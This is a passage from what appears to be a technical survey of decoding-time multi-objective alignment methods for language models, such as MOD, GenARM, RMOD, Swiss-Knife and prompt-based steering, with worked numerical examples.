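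Xie and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of share, but Lee and colleagues, who used a share of 0.7 in their tests, describe its good results on humour and helpfulness as sensitive to that choice. Both can be right, since a method can beat pure specialists at every share while its results still vary a good deal from one share to another.

A share close to 50% carries a separate risk because the two specialists are then nearly the same model, and much of the difference between them may be chance variation in training. With m = 0.55, a user who puts all the weight on one objective gets coefficients of 5.5 and −4.5, which would magnify that variation along with the real difference.

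Using the preference weights directly as coefficients, without the conversion, avoids this but narrows the range of trade-offs. With m = 0.6, a user who asks for 100% expertise would get the specialist trained on 60%. In the question-answering test, this shortcut did worse than pure specialists on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better on the other two pairs.

### Mixing next-token probabilities

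Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their probabilities. The rule for combining them follows from the closed-form solution for the KL penalty. A perfectly trained specialist for objective k gives each response the probability

π_k(y) = ref(y) × exp(r_k(y) / β) / Z_k

Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its preference weight, and multiply the results:

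π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_K(y)^w_K = ref(y)^(w₁ + … + w_K) × exp((w₁ × r₁(y) + … + w_K × r_K(y)) / β) / constant

The weights sum to one, so the first factor on the right is ref(y). The constant combines the specialists' Z values and is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The right-hand side is then the closed-form solution for the weighted sum. The product on the left is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, so this mean is the policy that MORLHF would ideally reach for the same weights. Computing it requires no further training and no reward model.

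For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model writes answers A, B and C 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The ideal expertise specialist writes A in 91.5% of responses, B in 8.3% and C in 0.2%, and the ideal accessibility specialist has the percentages for A and C swapped. The normalized, equally weighted geometric mean of the two is 26% for A, 48% for B and 26% for C, which matches a policy trained on the average score. The arithmetic mean, equivalent to picking a specialist at random for each request, is 46%, 8% and 46%.

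The geometric mean shares the weighted sum's weaknesses. With β = 0.1, it produces B only about 1% of the time, as MORLHF would.

The derivation also assumes all the specialists share the same reference model and the same β. If the expertise specialist was trained with β = 0.1 and the accessibility specialist with β = 0.2, equal weights give expertise twice the influence. Rescaling a reward before training has the same effect, so developers still have to put the objectives on comparable scales.

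### From whole responses to tokens

A model can't list every possible response, so MOD applies the geometric mean to one token at a time. For example, it might combine the specialists' probabilities for a technical term, a plain but accurate word and an everyday word.

| Next token | Expertise specialist | Accessibility specialist | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
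| Plain but accurate word | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Everyday word | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For the technical term, the square root of 0.6 × 0.1 is 0.245. For the plain word, the square root of 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.3. Dividing each value by the total of 0.79 gives the fourth column. The plain word ranks first because, when probabilities are multiplied, a low value from either specialist sharply reduces the result, while under the arithmetic mean a high value from the other can make up for it. The plain word still ranks first when the weight on expertise is between about 39% and 61%.

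In practice, the software multiplies each specialist's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by that specialist's preference weight, then adds the results. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, this gives the same result as raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling them to sum to one.

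The method is approximate because it works token by token. When whole responses are scored, one constant scales all their probabilities, but the constant for token probabilities depends on the text so far and is smaller where the specialists differ more.

Suppose both specialists begin with opening X half the time and opening Y half the time. After X, they both always write the same ending. After Y, the expertise specialist writes a technical ending 90% of the time and an everyday ending 10% of the time, and the accessibility specialist does the reverse. The geometric mean of the two specialists' probabilities for each whole response is 0.5 for X and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for each version of Y. Scaled to sum to one, these become 62.5% for X and 18.75% for each version of Y. If the rule is applied token by token, the two openings get equal probabilities, and so do the two endings of Y. Y then appears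 in 50% of responses instead of 37.5%, because the first token's probabilities don't reflect the specialists' later disagreement. Correcting this would require predicting, at each token, how far the specialists will diverge in the rest of the response.

The example uses random sampling, but Shi and colleagues look for the single response with the highest geometric mean, which doesn't require the scaling constants. Finding it would mean searching every response, so they take the best token at each step or use beam search, which keeps several partial responses and drops the weakest. Either method can discard an opening that would have led to the best response. Shi and colleagues list working with tokens rather than whole responses as one of their method's limitations.

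### Penalties other than KL

The KL penalty is one of the f-divergences, penalties that average a convex function f of the ratio policy(y) / ref(y) over the reference model's responses. Under such a penalty, the reward for specialist k equals β × f′(π_k(y) / ref(y)) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. Shi and colleagues average these rewards using the user's weights and convert the result back into a policy. For the KL penalty, f(x) is x × log x, so averaging the rewards means averaging logarithms, which yields the geometric mean.

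Other penalties lead to other ways of averaging the specialists' probabilities. Forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model, gives a weighted harmonic mean. In the three-token example, this raises the plain word's probability from 38% to 47%. The α-divergences give means that depend on α, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence has its own formula. For these penalties, the scaling constant is inside the formula and can't be divided out, so the decoding rule omits it. Shi and colleagues prove that the response this rule ranks highest is the one the reference model is most likely to write among those whose weighted sum reaches a certain threshold.

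Some f-divergences, such as total variation and chi-squared, don't work for combining specialists because they let a specialist give a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose one specialist writes only response A and the other only response C. Each specialist would behave the same way whether a third response, B, was an excellent compromise or a terrible one, so no rule for combining them could reliably determine whether to write B. The KL penalty avoids this problem because it never reduces a probability to zero.

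### Choosing between the two

| | Averaging parameters | Mixing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory while writing | one, after merging | all the specialists |
| Model runs per token | one | one per specialist |
| When a user changes the weights | merge again | change the weights in the formula |
| What the specialists must share | architecture and starting model | vocabulary |

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three specialists need about 42 gigabytes. If the specialists are small adapters on one shared model, they need much less extra memory, but MOD still runs the model once for each adapter. Averaging becomes less efficient when many users are online at once, because each different set of preference weights needs its own merged model or adapter. With MOD, all users can share the same specialists, because it applies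 the preference weights only after the specialists have produced their probabilities.

MOD's looser requirements let it combine models of different sizes, which averaging can't do. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general response quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. MOD's derivation gives no guarantee for this mixture, because the models didn't share a reference model.

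When the specialists do share one, the two approaches are closely related. If the specialists differ only in a linear final layer, averaging their parameters gives the same logits as averaging their outputs, so the merged model is identical to MOD. Rame and colleagues argue that averaging parameters also approximates a mixture of predictions as long as the parameters stay close together. This may explain why the two approaches performed similarly when Xie and colleagues compared them on LLaMA-2-7B. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the hypervolume was 1.06 with averaged pure specialists and 1.08 with MOD. For helpfulness and humour, it was 1.12 with averaged pure specialists and 1.09 with MOD.

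Bone Soups reached 1.24 on both pairs, so changing how the specialists were trained made more difference than changing how they were combined. However, skewed training may not account for the whole lead, because Xie and colleagues also pushed their merged models further from the starting model, which improved the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored responses with reward models and, for one pair in the question-answering test, with GPT-4, but used no human judges.

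### One badly trained specialist

A specialist that has learned little does limited harm under MOD. If the accessibility specialist in the three-token example gave every token the same probability, the equally weighted geometric mean would be 47%, 33% and 19%. These probabilities are closer together than the expertise specialist's own, but they rank the tokens in the same order.

A specialist's mistake does more harm when it is confident. If the faulty specialist assigns 99.8% probability to the third token and 0.1% to each of the others, the third token gets 88% under the geometric mean, compared with 55% under the arithmetic mean. Reducing the faulty specialist's weight to 10% makes the technical term the most likely token again, with 52% under the geometric mean.

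Shi and colleagues prove that if every specialist's log-probabilities are within L of their ideal values for all responses, the loss in performance is at most proportional to L, provided the specialists stay reasonably close to the reference model. The accuracy condition is demanding because it includes responses that a specialist almost never writes, and a compromise like B is often such a response. Reinforcement learning gives a specialist little practice on these responses, so their probabilities may be among the least accurate.

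When parameters are averaged, the damage depends on how far the faulty specialist has moved from the starting model. A specialist whose parameters changed ten times as much as another's contributes ten times as much change to an equally weighted merge, whether or not the change was useful. In MOD and Rewarded Soups, giving the faulty specialist a weight of zero removes it. Bone Soups has no equivalent setting for a user who cares about only one objective. With m = 0.6, the physicist's model is three times the expertise-leaning specialist minus twice the accessibility-leaning one, so any error in the second specialist is doubled in the merge.

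## Steering a frozen model with reward models or value functions

Combining specialist models still requires training a language model for each objective. A developer who already has reward models for expertise and accessibility can instead leave the language model frozen and use their scores to steer its output. Changing the trade-off then requires only new weights on the scores.

The simplest version, best-of-K, draws K finished responses, scores them and keeps the best. It can only choose among responses the frozen model writes. If one response in a thousand is both expert and readable, sixteen samples will include one about 1.6% of the time. Steering while the model writes can do better, because each choice affects everything that follows.

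### Why a half-written response is hard to score

Developers train reward models on finished responses, so a score for a fragment can be misleading. For example, an accessibility reward model may give a low score to the fragment "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, which means that" because it contains an unexplained term, although the next few words might explain it.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, note that some earlier methods scored fragments this way anyway, while others finished the response for every candidate token and scored the result. Finishing every candidate takes a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens at each step and about 100 tokens left to write on average, the model would generate about 200,000 tokens to produce a 200-token response.

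Two kinds of scorer avoid both problems. A value function predicts the final score from unfinished text, and an autoregressive reward model scores each token individually.

### Predicting the final score

The value of an unfinished response is the average score of the finished responses that the frozen model would write from that point. Suppose the frozen model writes answers A, B and C 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Before it writes anything, the value is 5.7 for both expertise and accessibility. If it then opens with the scattering law, which leads to A half the time and B the other half, the value rises to 7.25 for expertise and falls to 4.25 for accessibility.

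*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) describes two ways to train a value function. The first comes from an earlier method called FUDGE. The frozen model writes full responses, the reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict each final score from every unfinished version of that response. If the same opening leads once to a score of 9 and once to 5.5, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 7.25. The value function therefore learns the average score that follows an opening, which is the opening's value, without anyone having to calculate it.

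The other way, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a text equals the average value one token later, weighted by the frozen model's next-token probabilities. It trains the value function to match this average, computed from the function's own predictions, and to match the reward model's score at the end of the text. CD-Q can use existing responses from any source, but it needs the frozen model's probabilities during training.

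To steer token by token, the software adjusts the frozen model's probabilities:

new(token) ∝ ref(token) × exp(λ × V(text so far + token))

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to sum to one. A larger λ means stronger steering, so λ corresponds to 1/β.

This differs from the closed-form solution for the KL penalty, despite its similar form, because the value function assumes that the frozen model will write the rest of the response without steering. Suppose opening X always leads to a score of 6, and opening Y leads to 9 or 3 with equal probability. Both openings have a value of 6, so steering leaves their relative probability unchanged. With β = 1, the closed-form solution for whole responses would multiply the probability of Y relative to X by about ten, because it can favour the ending that scores 9. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token version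 is more restrictive than the usual goal of RLHF.

The value function can also steer the model in blocks. The frozen model writes K continuations of a fixed length, the value function scores them, and the software keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. The user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-K has to finish all K responses first. In the paper's experiments, block selection reached the same reward as best-of-K with as little as a tenth of the samples.

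To handle several objectives, developers add the value functions together, weighted by the preferences. This gives the exact expected value when the goal is a weighted sum of scores, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. But it doesn't work when the goal is to raise the lowest score, because an opening that leads to A or C with equal probability has balanced average scores, just as the coin flip did. A developer who wants B would have to train a separate value function on each response's lowest score.

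### Scoring each token

The autoregressive reward model from Xu and colleagues has the same structure as a language model. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Developers train it on comparisons between finished responses so that the preferred response gets the higher reward, and they don't have to label individual tokens. After training on harmlessness comparisons, the model gave high scores to words such as "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

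Xu and colleagues prove that this design doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Any reward can be turned into log-probabilities by subtracting the same constant from every response's score, which doesn't change how the responses compare with each other.

Their method, GenARM, multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by those of the reward models:

new(token) ∝ ref(token) × π₁(token)^(w₁ / β) × … × π_K(token)^(w_K / β)

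The table applies this rule, with equal weights, to the earlier choice between three words. Here the frozen model prefers the everyday word.

| Next token | Frozen model | Expertise reward model | Accessibility reward model | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Plain but accurate word | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
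| Everyday word | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The steered probabilities stay close to the frozen model's when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 the reward models outweigh the frozen model and the plain word becomes the most likely.

GenARM resembles MOD, which multiplies the probabilities of full specialist models. But GenARM relies mostly on its frozen model to generate text, so the reward models can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide a frozen model with 70 billion. Like MOD, GenARM is only approximate, because it rescales the probabilities at each token.

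A model trained with DPO can supply token scores without a separate reward model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after DPO and its probability before. This ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. If training raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the ratio is ten, although the token is still very unlikely. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. It handles a single objective.

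### One reward model for all the weights

GenARM needs a separate reward model for each objective and has to run all of them for every token. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single autoregressive reward model that takes the preference weights as input. According to *UniARM* (2026), which presents a later method of the same kind, GenARM uses the weights to combine separate reward models, while PARM uses them to combine groups of parameters inside one model. Panacea does something similar, but inside the language model that writes the response.

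With five objectives, PARM needs one reward-model run per token, compared with five for GenARM. But adding an objective such as humour is probably harder with PARM. GenARM needs only a new reward model for humour, whereas PARM's model would presumably need further training to learn how humour combines with the other objectives.

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small "doctor" model on token scores, which it computes by comparing a frozen "patient" model's probabilities under a prompt for helpful responses with those under a prompt for unhelpful ones. For several objectives, it uses one doctor per objective and multiplies the doctors' probabilities into the patient's, with adjustable exponents as in GenARM.

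### RMOD: new weights for every block

The methods above need someone to supply the preference weights. RMOD (robust multi-objective decoding), from Son and colleagues, calculates worst-case weights instead, with a new set for each block of text:

1. The frozen model writes K candidate blocks of B tokens each. In the main tests, both numbers are 16.
2. A value function predicts the final score on every objective for each candidate.
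3. A short calculation finds the worst-case weights for these candidates.
4. The software adds the candidate with the highest weighted total to the response, then returns to step 1.

Son and colleagues trained their value functions the same way as FUDGE. Each is a version of GPT-2 with one output per objective, so a single run gives all the values for a candidate.

The worst-case weights come from the earlier game between a policy and an opponent:

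max over policies π, min over weights w, of λ × (w₁V₁(π) + … + w_KV_K(π)) − KL(π, ref)

V_k(π) is the average value on objective k of the blocks that π writes, and the subscript K here counts the objectives. The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the opponent can move first without changing the result. For any fixed weights, the best policy is the usual closed-form solution:

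π(z) = ref(z) × exp(λ × total(z)) / Z(w)

Here total(z) is the weighted sum of block z's values. Taking logarithms shows that the KL penalty for this policy equals λ times its average total, minus log Z(w). Subtracting the penalty from λ times the average total therefore leaves only log Z(w). The opponent has to solve

min over w of log [ sum over blocks z of ref(z) × exp(λ × total(z)) ]

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. It has one unknown per objective, so minimizing it is fast compared with running a language model. At the minimum, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

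### What RMOD does with A, B and C

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely candidate blocks, and the scores in the original table are their values. The scores for expertise and accessibility are symmetric, so the worst-case weights are equal. The opponent chooses weights to minimise a quantity that, with λ = 0.5 as in the main tests, is 2.92 at equal weights and 3.19 with 80% of the weight on expertise. At equal weights, A and C have higher totals than B, the balanced answer, so RMOD picks one of them.

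The max-min guarantee still holds, because it concerns the expected values of a policy that chooses at random. In this example, the best policy chooses A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%, which gives an expected value of 5.86 on both objectives. To save computation, RMOD always takes the candidate with the highest total instead of sampling from this policy, so a single step can produce a block with values of 9 and 3.

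The next block can correct the tilt. Suppose RMOD has picked A and then has these candidates:

| Next block | Expertise | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| More of the derivation | 9 | 3 |
| A numerical example | 8 | 4.5 |
| A comparison with everyday life | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Every candidate now has a lower value for accessibility than for expertise, so moving any weight to expertise would raise every total. The opponent therefore puts all the weight on accessibility, and RMOD picks the everyday comparison. The expected scores are now 7.5 and 5.5, at least as good as B's on both objectives.

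Son and colleagues show such shifts in real responses. In one, RMOD put most of the weight on truthfulness in the first two blocks and gave weight to safety in the next two. In another example, the prompt was "What do you think is the ugliest part of your body?" With fixed equal weights, the response scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's response scored 1.41 and 1.15. It explained why ugliness is subjective and suggested where to find support for body image problems. These examples show how the method can work, but the researchers selected them, so they don't show how often it does.

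Later blocks can correct earlier ones only if enough text remains. A museum panel of about 100 words has roughly eight blocks of 16 tokens, and nothing can correct the last one. If each block is a complete response, no correction is possible. The order of the content also matters, because a beginner may stop reading during the derivation and never reach the everyday comparison.

Picking the candidate whose lowest value is highest would select B directly, but a similar rule did worse than an equally weighted sum in a related test. Son and colleagues drew 16 complete responses per prompt and kept the one whose lowest reward was highest. GPT-4o's scoring gave these responses a worst-case win rate of 52.6% against the frozen model, compared with 57% for responses chosen by the equally weighted sum. The researchers think the selection exploited errors in the harmlessness reward model. A rule that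 relies on one score at a time is especially vulnerable to such errors.

### Block size and λ

RMOD chooses more often when blocks are shorter. A 256-token response takes sixteen choices with 16-token blocks, but only one with 256-token blocks. The table shows the worst-case reward on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF.

| Candidates per block | 16-token blocks | 256-token blocks |
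|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

Choosing among 4 candidates per short block worked better than choosing among 16 per long block. But choosing more often, as short blocks require, also allows more drift from the frozen model. With 16 candidates per block, the upper limit on the KL divergence was 27.7 for short blocks and 3.0 for long ones.

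Blocks can also be too short. Son and colleagues tested block sizes from 4 to 128 tokens on UltraFeedback, and the worst-case reward improved most with 16 or 32. They suggest that the value function has difficulty telling very short blocks apart. Four tokens may provide little information about how the full response will turn out.

Son and colleagues also varied λ from 0.1 to 10. At low values the weights stayed nearly equal, and at high values they concentrated on harmlessness, the lower of the two rewards. The paper presents this as a property of the max-min problem, but it may come from the solution method, which starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps whose size grows with λ. A small λ can therefore leave the weights nearly equal.

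An exact solution can instead spread the worst-case weights more evenly as λ grows. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to generate two blocks, one scoring 6 on expertise and 4 on accessibility, the other scoring 4 and 5. With λ = 0.5, the exact weights put nothing on expertise, because accessibility has the lower average. They put 10% on expertise with λ = 1 and 31% with λ = 10. When λ is small, the policy stays close to the frozen model, so the worst-case weights fall on the objective with the lowest average. When λ is large, the policy can switch to whichever block scores higher under the weights, so the worst-case weights have to keep both blocks' weighted scores low.

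The calculation as printed also multiplies each candidate block's contribution by its probability, even though sampling already produces likely blocks more often. One very likely block could then determine most of the weights. A developer who wants a milder version of the worst-case rule would do better to limit how far the weights can move than to rely on λ.

### Distilling the result into a model

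RMOD generates sixteen blocks for every one it keeps. To avoid this extra computation, Son and colleagues used it to respond to 16,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of the frozen model on the responses. The distilled model generates a single response at normal speed without the value function, but the compromise between preferences is part of its parameters. To add humour as a preference, developers need a new value function, new RMOD responses and another round of fine-tuning.

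Neither version lets users set their own weights, so a physicist can't ask for 80% expertise. However, the same value functions also work with fixed weights, so a service could use RMOD only for users who haven't specified weights.

### Swiss-Knife: comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife, from Karmakar and colleagues, accepts the user's weights. At each step, a frozen model with 3 billion parameters proposes seven continuations. A frozen model with 7 billion parameters then scores them, using one DPO-trained adapter for each objective. The score is

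β × average over the candidate's tokens of [log p(token, with adapter) − log p(token, without adapter)]

This is the same ratio that Berdoz and colleagues use, averaged over the candidate's length. If an adapter makes every token 10% more likely, the average inside the formula is about 0.095. Developers can change an objective by swapping its adapter. The smaller model generates all the text, and the larger one only scores it.

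The software normalises each objective's scores across the seven candidates, so that an adapter's scale doesn't distort the weights, and adds them up. It then compares candidates in pairs instead of taking the highest total. When candidates with totals μ₁ and μ₂ meet, the first one's share of the win is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure the adapters' uncertainty about each candidate's words. Equal candidates get 50% each. A candidate gets 84% if its lead equals the combined uncertainty in the denominator, and 69% if that uncertainty is twice the lead. The full formula also rewards fluency. After five rounds of matches scored with Elo ratings, as used in chess, the software draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high ratings and totals.

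This draw is quite random at the published settings. If the seven candidates are evenly spaced and rank in the same order by rating and by total, the draw picks the best one about 23% of the time and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% for each under a uniform draw. These figures ignore a small penalty for uncertainty. This randomness may help explain why Swiss-Knife's output followed the requested weights only weakly.

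The system adds up the objectives before comparing candidates, so the comparisons don't change which compromise it favours. With equal weights, A and C still rank above B, but B would be chosen in about a fifth of draws purely because of the randomness.

### Protection against a biased scorer

Karmakar and colleagues designed the tournament partly to limit the damage from a biased scorer, such as one that overrates refusals. A bias matters only when it favours some candidates over others. If the top two totals are 0.1 apart, biases of just over 0.05 in opposite directions can reverse their order.

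They prove that with pairwise comparison and a random draw, a bias of size δ shifts the selection probabilities by at most

2 × (N − 1) × L × δ / (T × s)

N is the number of candidates, and L is the steepest slope of the comparison curve (about 0.4 for Φ). T is the temperature, which sets how random the draw is, and s is the combined uncertainty of the two least uncertain candidates. With seven candidates, T = 8 and s = 1, a bias of 0.1 can shift at most 6% of the probability.

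However, this stability comes more from the random draw than from the comparisons. A step in the same proof implies that a random draw based directly on the totals, without any matches, is also stable, with a shift of at most δ / T. A very high temperature makes either method almost insensitive to bias, but only because the scores then hardly affect the choice.

The theorem also leaves out a step used in the experiments. Swiss-Knife divides the ratings and totals by their spread before the final draw, which can turn a tiny difference between nearly tied candidates into a large one. Karmakar and colleagues derive the general form of their comparison rule from six conditions, but acknowledge that the derivation needs an extra assumption.

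Their experiment on pairwise comparison used 125 harmlessness prompts and a single objective. Average toxicity, as rated by a judge model, fell 47%, from 0.089 to 0.047. The number of highly toxic responses fell from nine (7.2%) to four (3.2%). Response quality hardly changed. A separate harmfulness rating also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance.

But the baseline was also a tournament, which decided each match outright, without using uncertainty, and left the adapters' totals out of the final draw. The result therefore supports graded wins over all-or-nothing ones, but doesn't show that a tournament is better than a random draw based on the totals. Karmakar and colleagues add that some of the improvement may come from evasive answers to harmless questions.

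A further test suggests that the uncertainty estimates contain little information about individual candidates. Shuffling them among the candidates made no clear difference to the results, while setting them all to zero gave slightly worse results than shuffling. The estimates reflect how sure an adapter is about the next word, not how accurate its score is. They seem to help only by making the matches less decisive in general.

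### When to steer a frozen model

This approach suits services whose objectives change too often to retrain a model each time. For example, a publisher that adapts explanations for many age groups could add a scorer for each new group and adjust the weights for each request. A scorer may also remain useful after the model it was built for is replaced. Mudgal and colleagues found that their value function still helped with a different frozen model, although its predictions are based on how the original model would finish a text.

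The main drawback is that every response takes more computation. The delay matters little for the museum's single panel, but the extra computation adds up for a school that needs thousands of explanations.

The choice of method also depends on access to the frozen model. Steering token by token requires the model's probability for every possible next token, which commercial services often don't provide. Selecting blocks with fixed weights requires only a way to sample continuations of a partly written response.

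These methods all need scorers that capture what users want. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness are easy to find. For expertise and accessibility, someone would first have to collect judgements from specialists and beginners. A user with an unusual request may be able to provide only a written description of it.

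## Steering with written descriptions alone

A written description needs no reward model or training data. The teacher can ask for an explanation that a physicist would accept and a beginner can read. Luo and colleagues list each preference in the prompt with a numerical weight and tell the model to attend to each one in proportion to its weight. This works with any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial ones, and adds only a few lines of input.

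Such a prompt gives users little control over the trade-off. MAESTRO also puts the weights in the prompt, but it trains the model to act on them. Without that training, the model hasn't learned what kind of text a weight of 0.7 should produce, and changing it to 0.6 may have no effect. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in a plain prompt, the responses were good but unevenly spread along the front. A prompt also doesn't adjust if the response starts to neglect one of the preferences.

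Even a single preference may have too little effect. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request for famous mathematicians. Adding that the user is a child barely changes the answer, which still credits Euclid with "the axiomatic method". But the added sentence slightly changes the model's token probabilities, and software can measure and amplify that change.

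### The signal in a description

To measure the change, the software runs the frozen model twice on the same unfinished text, once with the description in the prompt and once without:

signal(token) = log p(token, with description) − log p(token, without description)

The table applies this to the earlier choice between three words, with invented probabilities.

| Next token | No description | Expertise description | Accessibility description | Expertise signal | Accessibility signal |
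|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Plain but accurate word | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Everyday word | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.79 | 0 |

Both descriptions favour the plain word. Adding up the signals over a response gives a total for each preference. A total of 2 means the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write that response with that preference's description as without it.

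Swiss-Knife calculates the same ratio, but it compares the model with and without a DPO-trained adapter instead of a description. If the expertise description made the model the best policy for expertise, the total would equal the reward up to scale and a constant, by the formula that DPO uses. In practice, a prompt only approximates that policy. Luo and colleagues call the signal a surrogate reward and acknowledge that the derivation doesn't establish that the signal is accurate or comparable across preferences.

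One problem is that the signal measures how a description changes what the model would write anyway, not how well the text fits the description. The everyday word has an accessibility signal of zero because the model already writes it 60% of the time without being asked. A model that writes for beginners by default could therefore produce a very readable text with an accessibility total near zero.

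### Amplifying one signal

Linear Alignment adjusts the next-token scores directly, without changing the model's parameters. For small changes to the scores, the gain in value is roughly linear, so the best change of a given size is one step in the direction that raises the value fastest. That direction is unknown, so Gao and colleagues approximate it with the difference between the model's outputs with and without the written description. Developers choose the size of the step and judge it by reading the responses.

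*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lets users adjust how strongly a model responds to context such as "I am a toddler". The method multiplies the signal by a chosen number and adds the result to the token's log-probability. In the table above, the technical term has a probability of 60% under the expertise description. Adding the expertise signal to the log-probabilities once more raises this to 79%.

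Amplification strengthens everything that the description makes more likely, including clichés about the reader. In a slide example from *CoS* (Pandey, He and colleagues), a toddler asks about Newton's second law. The steered response has the speaker giggle and bounce the user on a knee before comparing the law to running around and playing. The steered answer about mathematicians in *Linear Alignment* also includes giggling.

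*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) amplifies the signal in many small steps at every token. It starts from the probabilities with the description in the prompt and moves them towards the tokens with the highest signal. It then recalculates the signal from the new probabilities and repeats. KL penalties limit how far the probabilities can move from the starting point and from the previous step. Each step has a closed-form solution, so the repeated steps require no further runs of the language model.

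OPAD, another 2025 method, treats the gap between the prompted and unprompted model as a reward. Luo and colleagues adopt its reasoning that if the prompted model is closer to the ideal policy than the unprompted one, moving away from the unprompted model while staying near the prompted one should bring the output closer still. The argument fails if the description makes the model worse, because amplifying the gap then moves the output further from the ideal policy.

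All four methods can handle several preferences only by listing them in one prompt, which produces one signal for the whole list. If the list moves the model mainly towards expertise, amplifying that signal increases the imbalance.

### Contrastive prompts

In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) give each objective its own signal by comparing an expert prompt, which encourages the objective, with an adversarial prompt, which discourages it. In their experiments, the expert prompt for helpfulness asks for detailed explanations, examples and answers to likely follow-up questions. The adversarial prompt asks for the bare minimum of information in a monotone voice, and encourages harmful advice.

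This comparison doesn't depend on what the model writes by default. If an adversarial prompt for accessibility reduces the everyday word's probability to 10%, the word's signal is log(0.6 / 0.1), or about 1.79, instead of zero.

To build the prompts, Fu and colleagues collect four responses to each of several queries and score them with a reward model. They show a language model the better half and have it generate another good response, then show it the worse half and have it generate another bad one. After three rounds, they take the queries with the widest range of scores, show a language model the best and worst responses, and ask it for an instruction that would encourage the better ones. They obtain the adversarial instructions in a similar way.

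So the method still needs a reward model for every objective, although not when generating text. The prompts can also inherit the reward model's biases. The helpfulness score became much more closely correlated with length over the rounds, so the researchers stopped after three. A user who wants a helpful but short answer would have to counteract that bias. Handwritten prompts would avoid the reward model, but when Fu and colleagues replaced the expert prompts with a single keyword for each objective, the front got worse. Removing the adversarial prompts also made it worse.

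The rule for combining objectives matters too:

new(token) ∝ w₁ × expert₁(token) / adversarial₁(token) + … + w_K × expert_K(token) / adversarial_K(token)

The software considers only tokens whose probability under the expert prompt is more than a tenth of the most likely token's. Because the rule adds the ratios, it has the same weakness as the arithmetic mean of specialists. Suppose the technical term has ratios of 6 for expertise and 1/6 for accessibility, the everyday word has 1/6 and 6, and the plain word has 1 for both. With equal weights, the technical term and the everyday word each get 43% and the plain word gets 14%. Raising each ratio to the power of its weight and multiplying the results would give all three the same probability.

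### MATO step by step

MATO, from Luo and colleagues, multiplies probabilities instead. It also tracks each preference separately while the model writes:

1. The frozen model reads the text so far without any description, with each description alone, and with all the descriptions and the user's weights in one combined prompt. With four preferences, that makes six runs per token.
2. For each preference, the software adds the latest token's signal to a running total.
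3. It raises the weights of preferences with low totals and lowers the others.
4. It merges the prompted probabilities using the new weights.
5. It amplifies the result and draws the next token.

For the third step, MATO uses the smooth version of the worst-case rule, with u_k as the user's weight on preference k and τ (also called the temperature) as the charge for moving the weights. The opponent minimises

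w₁ × total₁ + … + w_K × total_K + τ × KL(w, u)

By the argument that gave the best policy under a KL penalty, total_k + τ × log(w_k / u_k) must be the same for every preference at the minimum. Solving for w_k gives

w_k = u_k × exp(−total_k / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all preferences)

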